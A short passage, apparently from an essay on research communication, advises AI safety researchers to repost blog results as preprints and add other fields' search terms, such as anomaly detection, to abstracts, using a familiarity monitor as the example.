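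Safety researchers who want others to build on a result in a post can make it much easier to find by also releasing it as a preprint and using other fields' terms in the abstract. For the familiarity monitor, the abstract would include "out-of-distribution detection", "anomaly detection" and "Mahalanobis distance". These terms are a small version of Furnas and colleagues' list of aliases, and adding them takes a few minutes once the search is done.
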